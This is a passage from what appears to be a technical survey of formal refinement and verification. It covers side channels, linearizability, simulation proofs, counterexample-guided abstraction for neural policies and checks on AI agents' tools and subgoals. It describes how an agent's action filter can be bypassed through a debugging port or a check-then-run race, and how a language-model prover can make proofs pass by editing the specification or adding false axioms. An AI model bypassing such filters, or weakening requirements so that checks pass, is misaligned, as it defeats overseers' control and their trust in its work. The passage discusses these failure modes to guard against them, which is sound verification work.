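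Kammüller (2024), in *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, describes aircraft that detour around a secret location, which lets anyone watching a public flight-tracking website infer where it is. In the repaired model, the website shows each aircraft on its planned route and hides its real position. Noninterference then holds for people who look only at the website, but the proof would not cover an observer with a radio receiver, because aircraft broadcast their positions.

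Cryptographers deal with timing by making more of the machine's behaviour observable in the model. In constant-time programming, neither the branches a program takes nor the memory addresses it uses may depend on secrets. Addresses matter because a processor keeps recently used data in a fast cache, and an attacker can detect from access times which data is there. A compiler can destroy this property and still be correct in the usual sense, because replacing branch-free arithmetic with a branch on a secret leaves the output unchanged. In 2020, Barthe and colleagues modified CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, and proved that the modified version preserves the constant-time property. Their model records every branch and memory address, and they proved that if runs of the source program with different secrets produce the same record, so do runs of the compiled program.

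That record does not include speculative execution, which the Spectre attacks of 2018 exploit. Suppose a program checks that an index lies within an array before using it. While the processor waits for the result of the check, it predicts that the index is valid and continues. With an invalid index, it may read a secret byte and use that byte to choose the address of a second read. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the second read has already changed the cache. By timing later reads, the attacker can find out which address the second read used. In the program's official semantics, no run reads the secret byte. A proof that excludes Spectre therefore needs a model in which a run includes the instructions executed after a wrong prediction.

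AI services have similar leaks. Many assistants send their replies in small pieces as they generate them. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper can reconstruct part of an encrypted reply from the sizes of the network packets. The encryption was intact, but it guaranteed only the secrecy of the packets' content, not of their length.

### Coin flips and adversarial schedulers

The probability of an outcome is also a property of a whole set of runs, and a standard kind of refinement can change it. Suppose process A writes 0 to a shared register, and process B writes 1 and then flips a fair coin. A hostile scheduler, which sees the coin and controls all delays, tries to make the register's final value match it. If each write is atomic (a single indivisible step), the final value is settled by the time B flips the coin. It is 1 if A wrote before B, and 0 if A writes after B,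 even if A writes after the flip. The scheduler therefore succeeds with probability 1/2.

Now replace the register with three servers that each keep a copy. A writer asks all three for their latest version number, waits for two answers, and stores its value under the next higher number. If A and B use the same number, B's value wins. Suppose two servers answer A before B's write reaches them, and the third answers afterwards. B's write then completes, and B flips the coin while all three answers are still on their way to A:

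- If the coin shows 1, the scheduler delivers the two old answers. A uses the same version number as B, so B's value, 1, wins.
- If the coin shows 0, the scheduler delivers the newer answer among the first two. A uses a higher number, so A's value, 0, wins.

The final value now always matches the coin. Yet the replicated register is linearizable, meaning that every operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. Linearizability is the usual standard for replacing an atomic object, and it preserves the trace properties of programs that use the object. Golab, Higham and Woelfel showed in 2011 that linearizability does not preserve probability distributions.

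Golab and colleagues proposed a stronger condition, strong linearizability, which requires the order of operations to be fixed as the run unfolds, so that later events can add operations only at the end of the order. The replicated register violates this condition because the order of the two writes is still open when B flips the coin. Golab and colleagues proved that a scheduler that immediately sees every coin flip gains no power when strongly linearizable objects replace atomic ones. They also proved that no equally general condition exists for a weaker scheduler, which sees a flip only when the process that made it next operates on a shared object.

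Attiya and Enea connected this result to hyperproperties in 2019. They defined a stronger refinement in which every scheduler of the detailed system has a counterpart in the abstract one that produces the same set of traces. It preserves any hyperproperty that the abstract system satisfies under every scheduler. The specification that may print either bit does not satisfy secrecy in this sense, because it prints the secret under one of its schedulers. They proved that the stronger refinement holds exactly when there is a simulation relation in which the choice of each abstract step does not depend on what happens later in the run. Where no strongly linearizable implementation exists, or where one would be too slow, they suggest proving the program correct with a more detailed abstract object whose operations are not atomic.

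### Requirements on AI systems

Some fairness requirements are noninterference properties. In 2020, Urban and colleagues developed a method for certifying that a neural network's classification of a person does not depend on a sensitive attribute such as race. A violation consists of two inputs that differ only in that attribute and receive different results. Dwork and colleagues had proposed a broader requirement in 2012, that similar people receive similar outcomes, which is also a condition on pairs of people.

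The refinement paradox applies here too. Suppose a bank's lending policy is to approve strong applications, refuse weak ones and allow either decision in between. An applicant's religion does not affect which decisions the policy permits. A trained network that approves borderline applicants of only one religion still refines the policy, because it makes only permitted decisions. To rule this out, the bank has to specify the borderline decisions in the policy or compare two copies of the network on applicants who differ only in religion.

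Requiring equal approval rates for different groups neither implies nor follows from requiring a network to ignore religion. A network that ignores religion can still produce unequal rates if it uses a postcode that correlates with religion. Like the mean response time, an approval rate depends on the whole set of cases, and a refinement that removes some of the permitted decisions can change it.

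In 2025, Costa and colleagues proposed information-flow control for AI agents that read untrusted text and handle private data. Their system, Fides, labels the data an agent processes for confidentiality and trustworthiness, and ordinary software enforces the policy regardless of what the language model outputs. To claim secrecy for such an agent, an engineer still has to decide what outsiders can observe. If a private document influences which public web page the agent opens, the page's owner may learn something about the document even though the agent never sends any of its text.

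## Proving that the detailed system refines the model

A detailed system D satisfies every trace property of a model M if every trace of D is also a trace of M. D usually has infinitely many runs, and many of them never end, so nobody can compare them one at a time. The standard proofs compare single steps and extend the result to whole runs by induction.

### Matching states step by step

A forward simulation is a relation between the states of D and the states of M that meets these obligations:

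1. Every starting state of D matches some starting state of M.
2. If d matches m and D can step from d to d′, then either M can step from m to a state that matches d′, or d′ also matches m.
3. Matching states have the same observable facts.

For any run of D, one can then build, state by state, a run of M with the same observable facts. If a step of D changes no observable facts, M may stay in the same state.

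This last option is needed because detailed systems usually take more steps. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives the example of a clock that shows only hours. A clock that also shows minutes implements it, although it takes 59 steps between two changes of the hour. Comparing traces therefore requires ignoring repetitions. Such a proof does not show that D meets a deadline counted in steps, such as "stopped within two steps of the press", because D may take extra steps in between. The deadline has to refer to a clock that is an observable fact.

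If each state of D matches exactly one state of M, the relation is a refinement mapping. In Lamport and Merz's main example, the model reads integers and, after each one, outputs the average of those read so far. The model stores only their sum and count, while the detailed program stores the whole sequence. The mapping sends a sequence to its sum and length, leaving out the last input until the program has produced the output for it.

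The step obligation fails for a detailed state whose sequence contains something other than a number. No run reaches such a state, but the obligation covers every matched pair, reachable or not. The engineer therefore first proves the invariant that the sequence contains only integers and ends with any input still awaiting its output, and can then assume it at each step. The proof shows that the invariant holds in every starting state and that every step from a state where it holds leads to another such state.

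### Variables for the past and the future

D can refine M even when no refinement mapping exists. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, presented in 1988 and published in full in 1991) explains how this happens and how to repair it.

Sometimes the model stores information that the detailed system has discarded. Suppose the two averaging programs swap roles, so that the model keeps the whole sequence and the detailed program keeps only its sum and length. They still produce the same outputs, but the sum and length aren't enough to recover the sequence. The engineer therefore adds a history variable that records the detailed program's inputs without influencing anything else, and maps this variable to the model's sequence. A forward simulation doesn't need the variable, because it can match one detailed state to many abstract states.

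The model may also make a choice earlier than the detailed system does. Abadi and Lamport describe a system that displays ten arbitrary values. The model picks all ten before displaying any, while the detailed system picks each one as it displays it. The visible behaviour is the same, but whichever ten values a proof matches to the detailed system's starting state, the first value displayed may differ from the first of those ten. In a later note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Lamport recalls that Jim Saxe found a simple example for which history variables were not enough, and that Saxe devised a more complicated rule to handle it. Lamport replaced that rule with a prophecy variable, which predicts a future choice.

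Adding guesses is legitimate because every real run has a version in which all the guesses are right. If a guess is wrong, the run with that guess gets stuck, so the extra variable adds no visible behaviour. Where the model takes more steps than the detailed system, the engineer adds steps to the detailed system that change nothing visible.

Abadi and Lamport proved that if D refines M, history and prophecy variables are enough to produce a mapping under three conditions:

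- D is machine closed, so its fairness assumptions rule out no finite beginning of a run.
- For any finite piece of visible behaviour, M has only finitely many possible histories of its hidden state, not counting repetitions.
- If M forbids a run, one can tell from the visible part of the run and a finite piece of the complete run. This always holds if M states only a safety property.

A backward simulation can replace a prophecy variable, as *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (2026) notes. It requires every match of a detailed starting state to be a starting state of M. For each detailed step from d to d′ and each match m′ of d′, d must also have a match from which M can reach m′. Every detailed state must also have at least one match. Otherwise, a relation that matches nothing would pass the other checks, as Hesselink points out in *Eternity variables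 to prove simulation of specifications*.

Backward proofs need a further condition because runs have a beginning but may have no end. Suppose D prints the letter "a" forever, while M picks a number at the start, prints that many letters and stops. M can produce every finite piece of D's output, and a backward simulation exists, but M cannot print forever. *Forward and Backward Simulations* excludes such cases by requiring each detailed state to match only finitely many abstract states. Without this condition, the proof still carries over safety properties, because any violation shows in a finite piece of a run, but it does not carry over "the printing eventually stops".

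### The refinement calculus

For sequential programs, engineers can work with formulas about the start and end of execution. The weakest precondition wp(P, R) describes all the states from which program P is certain to stop in a state satisfying R. If P subtracts one from an integer x and R is x ≥ 0, then wp(P, R) is x ≥ 1. If P may choose between two commands, both must lead to R. Q refines P, written P ⊑ Q, when

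wp(P, R) ⇒ wp(Q, R) for every R.

Whatever P is certain to achieve, Q is therefore certain to achieve from at least the same states.

A specification [pre, post] requires a program that starts in a state satisfying pre to stop in a state satisfying post. Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, give two basic rules for refining it:

- *Weaken the precondition.* [pre, post] ⊑ [pre′, post] if pre implies pre′. The program then has to work from more starting states.
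- *Strengthen the postcondition.* [pre, post] ⊑ [pre, post′] if pre and post′ together imply post. This can reduce the program's choice of results.

The halving program of Morgan and colleagues illustrates both rules, since its refinement also handles 7 and always returns 3 for 6.

*Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) derives whole programs by applying such rules step by step. The steps can be local because the usual ways of combining commands are monotonic: if P ⊑ Q, then replacing P with Q inside a larger program refines the larger program. Morgan and colleagues prove this for sequences, branches and loops. Some constructs are not monotonic. Cavalcanti and colleagues mention private attributes in object-oriented languages, since a refined class may no longer have an attribute that the surrounding code uses. Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee that a replacement is safe when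 other threads can see the program partway through, because weakest preconditions describe only its start and end.

### A set of forbidden actions stored as a list

Suppose a filter sits between an AI agent and its tools. The abstract model represents the forbidden actions as a set F, and the program stores them in a list L. This extends an example from Cavalcanti and colleagues, who add an element to a set stored as a sequence.

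| Operation | Model | Program |
|---|---|---|
| start | F is empty | L is empty |
| forbid a | add a to F | append a to L unless L already contains it |
| permit a | remove a from F | delete the first a in L, if there is one |
| check a | answer "blocked" if a is in F, otherwise "allowed" | search L from the front and answer "blocked" if a turns up, otherwise "allowed" |

The laws for preconditions and postconditions cannot compare the two versions directly, because one is about F and the other about L. The missing link is a gluing invariant, a statement about both sets of variables that specifies which states match. Here it is

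F = set(L), and no action occurs twice in L,

where set(L) is the set of actions in the list. The engineer has to show that the invariant holds at the start, that each operation preserves it, and that "check" gives the same answer in both versions:

- *Start.* An empty list contains no actions and no duplicates.
- *Forbid.* If a is already in L, it is also in F, and neither changes. Otherwise, the new list contains exactly the actions in F ∪ {a}, and a occurs once.
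- *Permit.* If a is in L, it occurs only once, so deleting it leaves exactly the actions in F without a. If a is not in L, neither version changes.
- *Check.* The search finds a exactly when a is in F.

The program never needs F, so the engineer can delete it. For "forbid", the translated specification only requires that the action a be added to set(L), so a could go anywhere in the list. Requiring it to go at the end strengthens the postcondition.

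Suppose the engineer leaves "no action occurs twice" out of the invariant. The proof for "permit" then fails on the list (email, email). Deleting the first entry leaves email blocked in the program, but the model allows it. The program never produces this list, so the proof fails because the invariant is incomplete, not because the program has a bug. If the programmer had forgotten to check for duplicates before appending, the proof that "forbid" preserves the full invariant would fail because of a real bug.

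### How such proofs go wrong

Suppose the list has room for only 100 actions. The engineer writes this limit into the postcondition of "forbid", which now requires L to contain a and everything it contained before, and to have at most 100 entries. If L already holds 100 other actions, no program can satisfy this postcondition. Morgan and colleagues catch the mistake with a feasibility test, which requires that for every state satisfying the precondition, some final state satisfies the postcondition. An engineer who skips the test may never notice the mistake if the project stops at a detailed specification. If the project continues to code, development eventually gets stuck, because an infeasible specification has only infeasible refinements, none of which is an executable program.

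Adding "L has fewer than 100 entries" to the precondition makes the specification feasible, but it no longer constrains what the program does when the operator tries to forbid a 101st action. The change is not valid in the refinement calculus, because the model's precondition and the gluing invariant must together imply the program's precondition. They don't, since the model allows the operator to forbid a new action at any time.

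Event-B, a notation for refining models of systems, treats a similar change differently. An Event-B model consists of events, each with a guard that must be true for the event to happen. Refinement may strengthen guards, since an event that does not happen adds no trace. If refinement gives the event "forbid" the guard "L has fewer than 100 entries", the refinement proof succeeds, although the operator can no longer forbid anything once the list is full. Checking for deadlock does not reveal the problem either, because the filter can still answer "check". The engineer has to prove separately that "forbid" remains possible whenever it was possible in the abstract model.

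A badly chosen matching can hide a violation. Suppose the agent can also reach its tools through a debugging port that bypasses the filter. If the engineer treats traffic on this port as internal, a forbidden action sent through it counts as a step that changes nothing visible, and the simulation proof succeeds. Obligation 3 exposes the violation only if the observable facts include the port's effects. It is therefore safer to list every route through which an action can reach a tool, and use that list to fix the observable facts, before looking for a matching. A self-contradictory gluing invariant is easier to detect. It matches no states, so all the step obligations hold trivially, but the obligation for starting states fails.

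Concurrency can break refinement when one abstract step becomes several. In the model, the filter checks an action and runs it in a single step. The program checks and runs the action in separate steps, so if the operator forbids the action between them, the program runs a forbidden action, which the model never does. A proof that covers only the filter's code misses this, but a forward simulation of the whole system fails at the step that runs the action, because that step has no abstract counterpart. The engineer can put a lock around both steps or weaken the model to accept any action that was allowed at some moment between the request and its execution.

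The weaker model resembles linearizability. The filter's operation takes effect at the moment of the check, but in other programs, when an operation takes effect depends on later events. Lamport and Merz discuss an algorithm that repeatedly reads several registers in sequence until two successive passes agree. Suppose a register changes just after the second pass reads it. If nothing else changes, the passes agree and the reader returns the old value, so the read took effect before the change. If another register changes before the second pass reaches it, the reader has to make another pass and may return the new value, in which case the read took effect after the first change.

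A direct proof would require predicting these later writes. Lamport and Merz instead write a model, equivalent to the original, that collects all the results a read could return and picks one at the end. A history variable is enough to prove that the algorithm refines this new model. Proving that the new model refines the original takes a prophecy variable, which predicts which result will be picked. They say they had never managed to use the older kind of prophecy variable on a realistic example. Their new kind predicts which of several listed actions will come next.

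Proofs about separate components can also be circular. Suppose agents A and B forward commands to each other, and each has a proof that it never sends a forbidden command as long as it never receives one. If each forwards only commands from earlier steps, and neither has a forbidden command at the start, then neither ever sends one. But if they can forward a command in the same step they receive it, both may send a forbidden command at once, each having received it from the other, without either breaking its guarantee. To catch this, the engineer proves "nobody has sent a forbidden command" as an invariant of the combined system, assuming at each step only what was true before that step. A delay does not make circular proofs of liveness sound, because if each agent guarantees only that it will write once the other has written, both can wait forever.

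### Language models that write both the model and the proof

Finding a gluing invariant takes insight, and large developments produce hundreds of proof obligations. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this work. The system takes requirements in ordinary language and plans a series of refinements, with gluing invariants between the levels. It then writes an Event-B model for each level and repairs it until every proof succeeds or the attempts run out.

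Conventional software checks the results. A model checker first looks for counterexamples to a proposed gluing invariant and for contradictions. The system then attempts the proofs that involve the invariant before any others, and adds the invariant to the model only if these checks succeed. When a proof fails, the language model chooses from a fixed list of small changes, such as strengthening a guard, adding an axiom or filling in a value in the proof. After each change to the model, the system replays all earlier proofs.

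One test case was a search for the smallest value of a function. PAT-Agent, an earlier system that relies on a model checker, produced a model that worked only if the smallest value was 3, and the model checker found no fault. GPT-5 alone produced a model that could stop at an arbitrary position. Event-B Agent started with a model that contained only the final result, then added the search, with the gluing invariant that the current candidate is the smallest value examined so far.

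Wang and colleagues tested the system on 27 developments averaging 182 obligations each. It proved 97.9% of the obligations and took about 74 minutes per development. By their measure, the final models fulfilled 93.8% of the requirements, compared with 75.8% for PAT-Agent.

The system did worse on the obligations that link one level to the next, proving all of them for simple developments but only 82% for complex ones, or 47% without the guidance on repairs. The unproved obligations also cast doubt on the fulfilment figure, which assumes that a requirement met at one level stays met at later ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a failed refinement obligation leaves it unclear which requirements are affected. All the experiments used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so current models would probably leave fewer obligations unproved.

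The main benefit is that nobody has to trust the language model's gluing invariants or proofs, because wrong ones fail the checks. But the language model also writes and edits the specification, so it can make a proof succeed by changing what has to be proved. More than half of the successful repair operations changed the formal model, either alone or together with the proof. Provers check each repaired proof against the edited model, and Wang and colleagues argue that repairs therefore do not affect soundness. However, the edited model may no longer express the original requirement.

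One of their own examples shows how this can happen. The search requirement is that the final position j lies in the domain of the function f and that f(j) is the smallest value. The first invariant was "if the search has found a position j, then f(j) is the smallest value". The tools rejected this because f(j) is undefined when j lies outside the domain. The repaired invariant was "if the search has found a position j *and j is in the domain*, then f(j) is the smallest value". The system calls this operation "strengthen invariant", but an extra condition in the if-clause makes the invariant weaker. It now also holds when the search has found a position outside the domain, which the requirement forbids. No harm resulted, because the event that ends the search keeps j inside the domain.

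Added axioms are riskier, because the system assumes them without proof. One repair rule applies when the goal is x = y and the formal model already implies f(x) = f(y). The language model may then add the axiom that f(x) = f(y) implies x = y, if it rates the axiom as suitable. The axiom is reasonable if f gives each employee's badge number, but a prover also accepts it when f gives each employee's job title and the axiom is false.

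The safest division of labour is for people to settle the abstract model, its axioms and the observable facts before the language model starts work. The language model can then propose gluing invariants and proofs freely, while people review every new axiom, strengthened guard or changed requirement. People can also test the specification on programs known to be wrong. For example, if a filter that ignores every "forbid" request passes the proof, the specification is too weak.

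## Refining an abstraction with counterexamples

A refinement proof needs a suitable abstract model. A tool can build one automatically by starting with a very coarse abstraction and using each failed check to find where it needs more detail. Clarke, Grumberg and three colleagues published this method, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), in 2000 and a fuller version in 2003. Researchers have since extended it from circuits and programs to the policies of trained neural networks.

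### The loop

The tool takes a description of the detailed system and a set of error states that the system must never reach. It then repeats four steps:

1. *Build.* Group the states into blocks to get an over-approximation, in which one block leads to another if any of its states does.
2. *Check.* Search for a path from a starting block to an error block. If there is none, the system is safe by the preservation theorem, and the tool stops.
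3. *Replay.* If there is a path, try to follow it in the detailed system. Take the starting states in the first block, compute which states of the second block they can reach, and continue along the path. If the replay reaches an error, the violation is real, and the tool stops.
4. *Split.* If the replay gets stuck, the path is spurious. The block where it got stuck contains states that the replay reached and states that can take the path's next step, but no state of both kinds. Split the block to separate the two kinds, and return to the first step.

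*A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) formalizes the idea that a failed check shows only that the current abstraction is too weak to prove safety.

### A counter with eight values

Suppose x starts at 0, each step adds 2 modulo 8 (so 0 comes after 6), and x = 5 is an error. The counter only ever takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6. An engineer groups the eight possible values into the blocks {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4, 6, 7} and {5}. Because 3 steps to 5, the abstraction contains the error path

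{0, 1, 2, 3} → {5}.

The replay starts at 0, which steps to 2 and not to 5, so the path is spurious. The path exists only because 0 shares a block with 3.

The predicate "x is even" separates them. A predicate is a statement that is true or false in each state, and adding one splits every block into the states where it is true and those where it is false. The blocks become {0, 2}, {1, 3}, {4, 6}, {7} and {5}. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so {0, 2} and {4, 6} lead only to themselves and each other. No path reaches {5}, so the counter is safe.

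A tool could also separate 0 from 3 by splitting off 3 alone. If it always splits off just the state that can take the path's next step, it needs four rounds:

| Shortest error path | Replay | State split off |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} → {5} | 0, then 2 | 3 |
| {0, 1, 2} → {3} → {5} | 0, then 2 | 1 |
| {0, 2} → {4, 6, 7} → {1} → {3} → {5} | 0, then 2 | 2 |
| {0} → {2} → {4, 6, 7} → {1} → {3} → {5} | 0, 2, 4, then 6 | 7 |

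The proof then succeeds, but the abstraction has seven blocks for eight values, so it saves almost nothing. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that removing one spurious path can leave error paths of other lengths for later rounds to remove.

Craig interpolation, the subject of that survey, is a common way to find predicates. The tool looks for a statement that follows from the part of the path before the failure, contradicts the part after it, and mentions only variables both parts share. For the counter's first path, the part before the failure is "x is 0" and the part after is "x + 2 is 5". Both "x is even" and "x is not 3" meet these conditions, so interpolation alone does not guarantee the better choice.

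Hardware tools have the same difficulty. *NeuroAbs* (2026) simplifies a circuit description by replacing the results of some statements with unknown values. A coarse simplification can produce many counterexamples, so the tool first reduces each one to the inputs that matter for the violation. If the only input that matters is an unknown value the tool introduced, the simplification was too coarse, and the tool restores the original statement.

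### Paths that a neural policy would never take

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. If a neural network computes the policy, an abstract path can be spurious even though the environment allows every step, because at some step the network would choose a different action.

Suppose the charger is inside the staff area, and the robot's network drives it through the door only when its battery is below 5%. The robot always reaches the door with 60% charge. One block of the abstraction contains every state in which the robot is at the door, whatever its charge. Since the network enters from some of these states, the abstraction has a path into the staff area. In the replay, the robot could physically enter, but the network turns it back because its charge is 60%.

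In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) built a refinement loop for such cases. The loop automates policy predicate abstraction, a 2022 method that depended on handwritten predicates. The abstraction keeps a step between two blocks only if the network chooses the required action in at least one state where the step is possible. A constraint solver can check this with a single copy of the network, whereas bounded model checking, which searches directly for violating runs up to a fixed length, needs a copy for every step of the run.

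When the check finds an error path, the tool first checks whether the surroundings allow any run with the same actions. If not, it refines in the ordinary way. Otherwise, it takes one such run and evaluates the network at each state. At the first state where the network's action differs from the one on the error path, the tool looks up a witness, a state in the same block where the network selects the required action, and adds predicates that separate the two states. For the robot, the witness might be a state with 3% charge, and the new predicate "the battery is above 3%". The next round might find a witness at 4% and add "above 4%". The splits approach the network's real threshold without anyone having to work out what it is.

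The tool tests only one run per round, so it can dismiss an error path that another run would have confirmed. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still ends with the right answer. It ends because each round separates at least two states that previously shared a block, and the method assumes finitely many states, described by whole numbers within fixed limits.

They tried the tool on 27 combinations of task and network. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle, and driving packages across a bridge with limited capacity. Every network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. With 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per case, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found real violations in 6, and left 7 undecided. The proofs took between under 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. The slowest, for a puzzle policy with 64 neurons per layer, took 66 rounds and ended with 128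 predicates. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv, given the same networks as ordinary constraints, proved none of the policies safe, although it found some of the violations faster. All six violations were at most four steps long.

Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, extended the method to policies that choose only among the actions available in the current state. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extended it to policies made of decision trees. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that policy predicate abstraction needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task. Such a model is much harder to supply for a hospital corridor than for a sliding-tile puzzle.

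### Retraining on the refined abstraction

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) makes the network easier to verify by changing its input. The tool divides the possible states into boxes and gives the network only the lower and upper bounds of the current box, so the network outputs the same action everywhere in that box. The tool can then work out which states the system can reach from a box using only that action and the equations of motion, without analysing the network's internal structure.

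After each training episode, the tool checks the ACTL requirements. If one fails, the tool splits the boxes where it fails and continues training on the finer ones. It splits only along the quantities that the requirement mentions. In the Mountain Car task, the network has to drive a car up a hill, and the state consists of position and velocity. If "the car eventually reaches the hilltop" fails in a box with positions from 0 to 0.2, the tool cuts the box at 0.1 and leaves the velocity range whole. This limits the number of boxes, but it cannot separate states that differ only in velocity.

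Trainify splits a failing box without replaying the counterexample to check whether it is real or spurious. Jin and colleagues explain that it is difficult to trace such a box back to a particular starting state. Splitting every failing box adds rounds of training and checking. The loop can continue even after a real violation, since further training may remove it.

Trainify compared its networks with conventionally trained ones on six control tasks, in 16 combinations of task, network and requirement. Trainify verified its own networks in all 16 cases, while a separate tool, Verisig 2.0, verified the conventional networks in 8. These counts overstate Trainify's advantage, because Verisig did not support the requirement in six of the other eight cases and was inconclusive in two. Simulations found violations by the conventional networks in three of those eight cases, and none by Trainify's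 networks in any of the 16.

Checking time is a more informative comparison. When the hidden layers for Mountain Car grew from 16 to 200 neurons, Trainify's average time to check the hilltop requirement rose from 27 to 29 seconds per round, while Verisig's time rose from 46 seconds to over an hour.

The proof applies only if the deployed controller also converts each measurement into a box before passing it to the network. It covers only the final network. Retraining can break a requirement that an earlier version met, so Trainify checks every requirement again after each episode.

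### What the loop can handle in 2026

In the newest work on policy predicate abstraction, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) allows actions to have random outcomes, such as a block sometimes falling onto the table, and bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A counterexample is now a set of paths whose combined probability is too high. It can be spurious even if each path is possible, because the paths may need different starting states. The networks are no larger than in 2023, again with two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons.

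The tool completed the analysis in 16 of 32 cases. In ten of these, it found that the worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome was at least 95%, and in the other six that it was at least 17%. The method can therefore measure how risky a policy is, but it certified none as low-risk in this experiment. Ten of the 16 unfinished cases ended with a range from 10% to 100%, which is nearly useless. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers finished only one of the 32 cases.

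These tasks have whole-number states. For continuous motion, *S³* (Peper, Gast and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method, which adjusts the sizes of grid cells before any checking starts, with two baselines, the loop and an older method that chooses one cell shape for the whole grid. The three test systems were a simple spiral motion, a steered vehicle avoiding an obstacle, and Mountain Car under a pretrained neural policy. Each method had roughly the same budget of cells. The table gives the share of the truly safe or successful region that each method certified, and the total time.

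| System | Cells | Counterexample loop | One cell shape | Adjusted cell sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 10,000 | 94%, 24 s | 93%, 0.3 s | 93%, 0.3 s |
| Mountain Car | 10,000 | 44%, 2 min | 28%, 21 s | 30%, 23 s |
| Vehicle | 1,000,000 | 45%, 71 min | 81%, 19 min | 79%, 18 min |

The loop did best on the neural policy, but still certified less than half of the region where the policy succeeds. On the vehicle, it took almost four times as long as the other methods and certified much less. Peper and colleagues suggest combining the methods, so that the loop makes only the final adjustments for a particular requirement.

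The vehicle's state has only three dimensions, but a grid with 100 divisions per dimension already has a million cells, and a fourth dimension would raise that to a hundred million. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, judge formal verification of temporal requirements intractable for systems with many dimensions or long runs. The most mature tools check a single decision, such as whether a robot facing an obstacle ever chooses to drive forward. Such checks can pass at every step while small errors add up to a collision. An AI agent built on a language model has billions of parameters and no fixed list of states, so applying these loops to it directly is far off. The practical course is to verify only the software around the model, as Moon and Varshney did.

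### What a finer abstraction preserves

A safety requirement that holds on a coarse abstraction also holds on every finer one, so a tool checking several requirements does not need to recheck those it has already proved.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove a version of this for a checker that decides whether an AI agent may adopt a new subgoal. Let T be the set of action sequences that could really follow, and let A₁ and A₂ be a coarse and a finer abstraction of it, so that

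T ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁.

The safety check requires every sequence in the abstraction to stay within the approved task and avoid all forbidden states. If every sequence in A₁ passes, so does every sequence in A₂ and in T. A refusal based on a real forbidden sequence also stands after refinement, because that sequence belongs to all three sets. If the check on A₁ was inconclusive, refinement may lead to approval. Refinement alone cannot justify a new refusal, because the checker would also have to show that a forbidden sequence in A₂ is real.

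The theorem does not cover rules that can switch between true and false as the set of sequences shrinks. An example is the rule "if the agent might send an email, it must also have the option of asking a person first". The rule holds in a coarse abstraction that contains both actions. It becomes false if a refinement removes asking because the agent cannot actually do it, and true again if a further refinement removes sending email for the same reason. The checker must evaluate such a rule again after each refinement, as with the claim that an operator can always stop a robot.

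The theorem also assumes that the approved task and T stay the same. It guarantees nothing after Trainify retrains a network, because the new network can produce different sequences.

### When the loop does not stop

The loop must end if there are finitely many states, since in the worst case every state gets its own block. This guarantee can be of little practical use, as with the seven undecided policies of 2023. The loop may run forever on a system with infinitely many states, even if the problem is trivial.

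If the counter ranges over all the integers, x starts at 0 and each step adds 2 without wrapping around. The error is still 5. A tool that splits off one state at a time first removes 3, then 1, −1, −3, and so on. Each round correctly eliminates a spurious path, and the next round finds a longer one. The predicate "x is even" would end the search at once. A week-long run without an answer is therefore not evidence that the error is reachable or unreachable, but an engineer who looks at the predicates the tool keeps adding may spot the missing pattern.

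### When the loop stops too soon

The loop refines an abstraction only after a failed proof. If the abstraction omits a behavior of the real system, the proof may succeed, and the loop then ends without adding the missing behavior.

If the real device behind the eight-value counter occasionally adds 1 instead of 2, it can go from 0 to 2 to 4 to 5, which is the error. But if the engineer's description includes only the steps of 2, the tool adds "x is even", finds no error path and reports that the counter is safe. Replaying a counterexample would not have exposed the omission either, because the tool replays paths on the engineer's description, not on the device.

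If the description includes the steps of 1, the abstraction has a step from {4, 6} to {5}, the check finds a path through it, and the replay confirms 0, 2, 4, 5 as a real violation. Missing behaviour in the abstraction can produce a false proof, whereas extra behaviour slows the loop. To find a missing step, the engineer has to compare the description with the device, for example by looking for a recorded step that the description does not allow.

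An abstraction can also lose behaviour through errors in the tool's own calculations. To find the successors of a box, Trainify computes the largest and smallest values that each quantity can take after one step. In Jin and colleagues' Mountain Car example, a box covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The new velocity is the old one plus 0.001 minus 0.0025 · cos(3 · position), and they give its range as −0.0035 to 0.0165. But a car at position 0 with velocity 0.02 gets a new velocity of 0.0185, which is outside that range. This may only be a sign error in the printed example, since the lower bound would be right if the 0.001 were subtracted, and the simulations found no violations by the trained networks. If the tool did compute too narrow a range, though, the abstraction could lack a real step, and the requirements would become easier to prove.

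## Carrying a probability bound into a more detailed model

Many systems can meet a safety requirement only with high probability, not with certainty. For example, a camera sometimes misses a person, and a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. The usual abstract model is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, a policy picks an action, and the model gives the probability of each possible next state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no actions to choose.

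A typical claim about an MDP is that, under every policy, the chance of reaching a bad state within T steps is at most p. Trace inclusion does not preserve this claim. The robot might enter the staff area with probability 0.0001 in the model and 0.5 in the detailed system, although both have the same traces.

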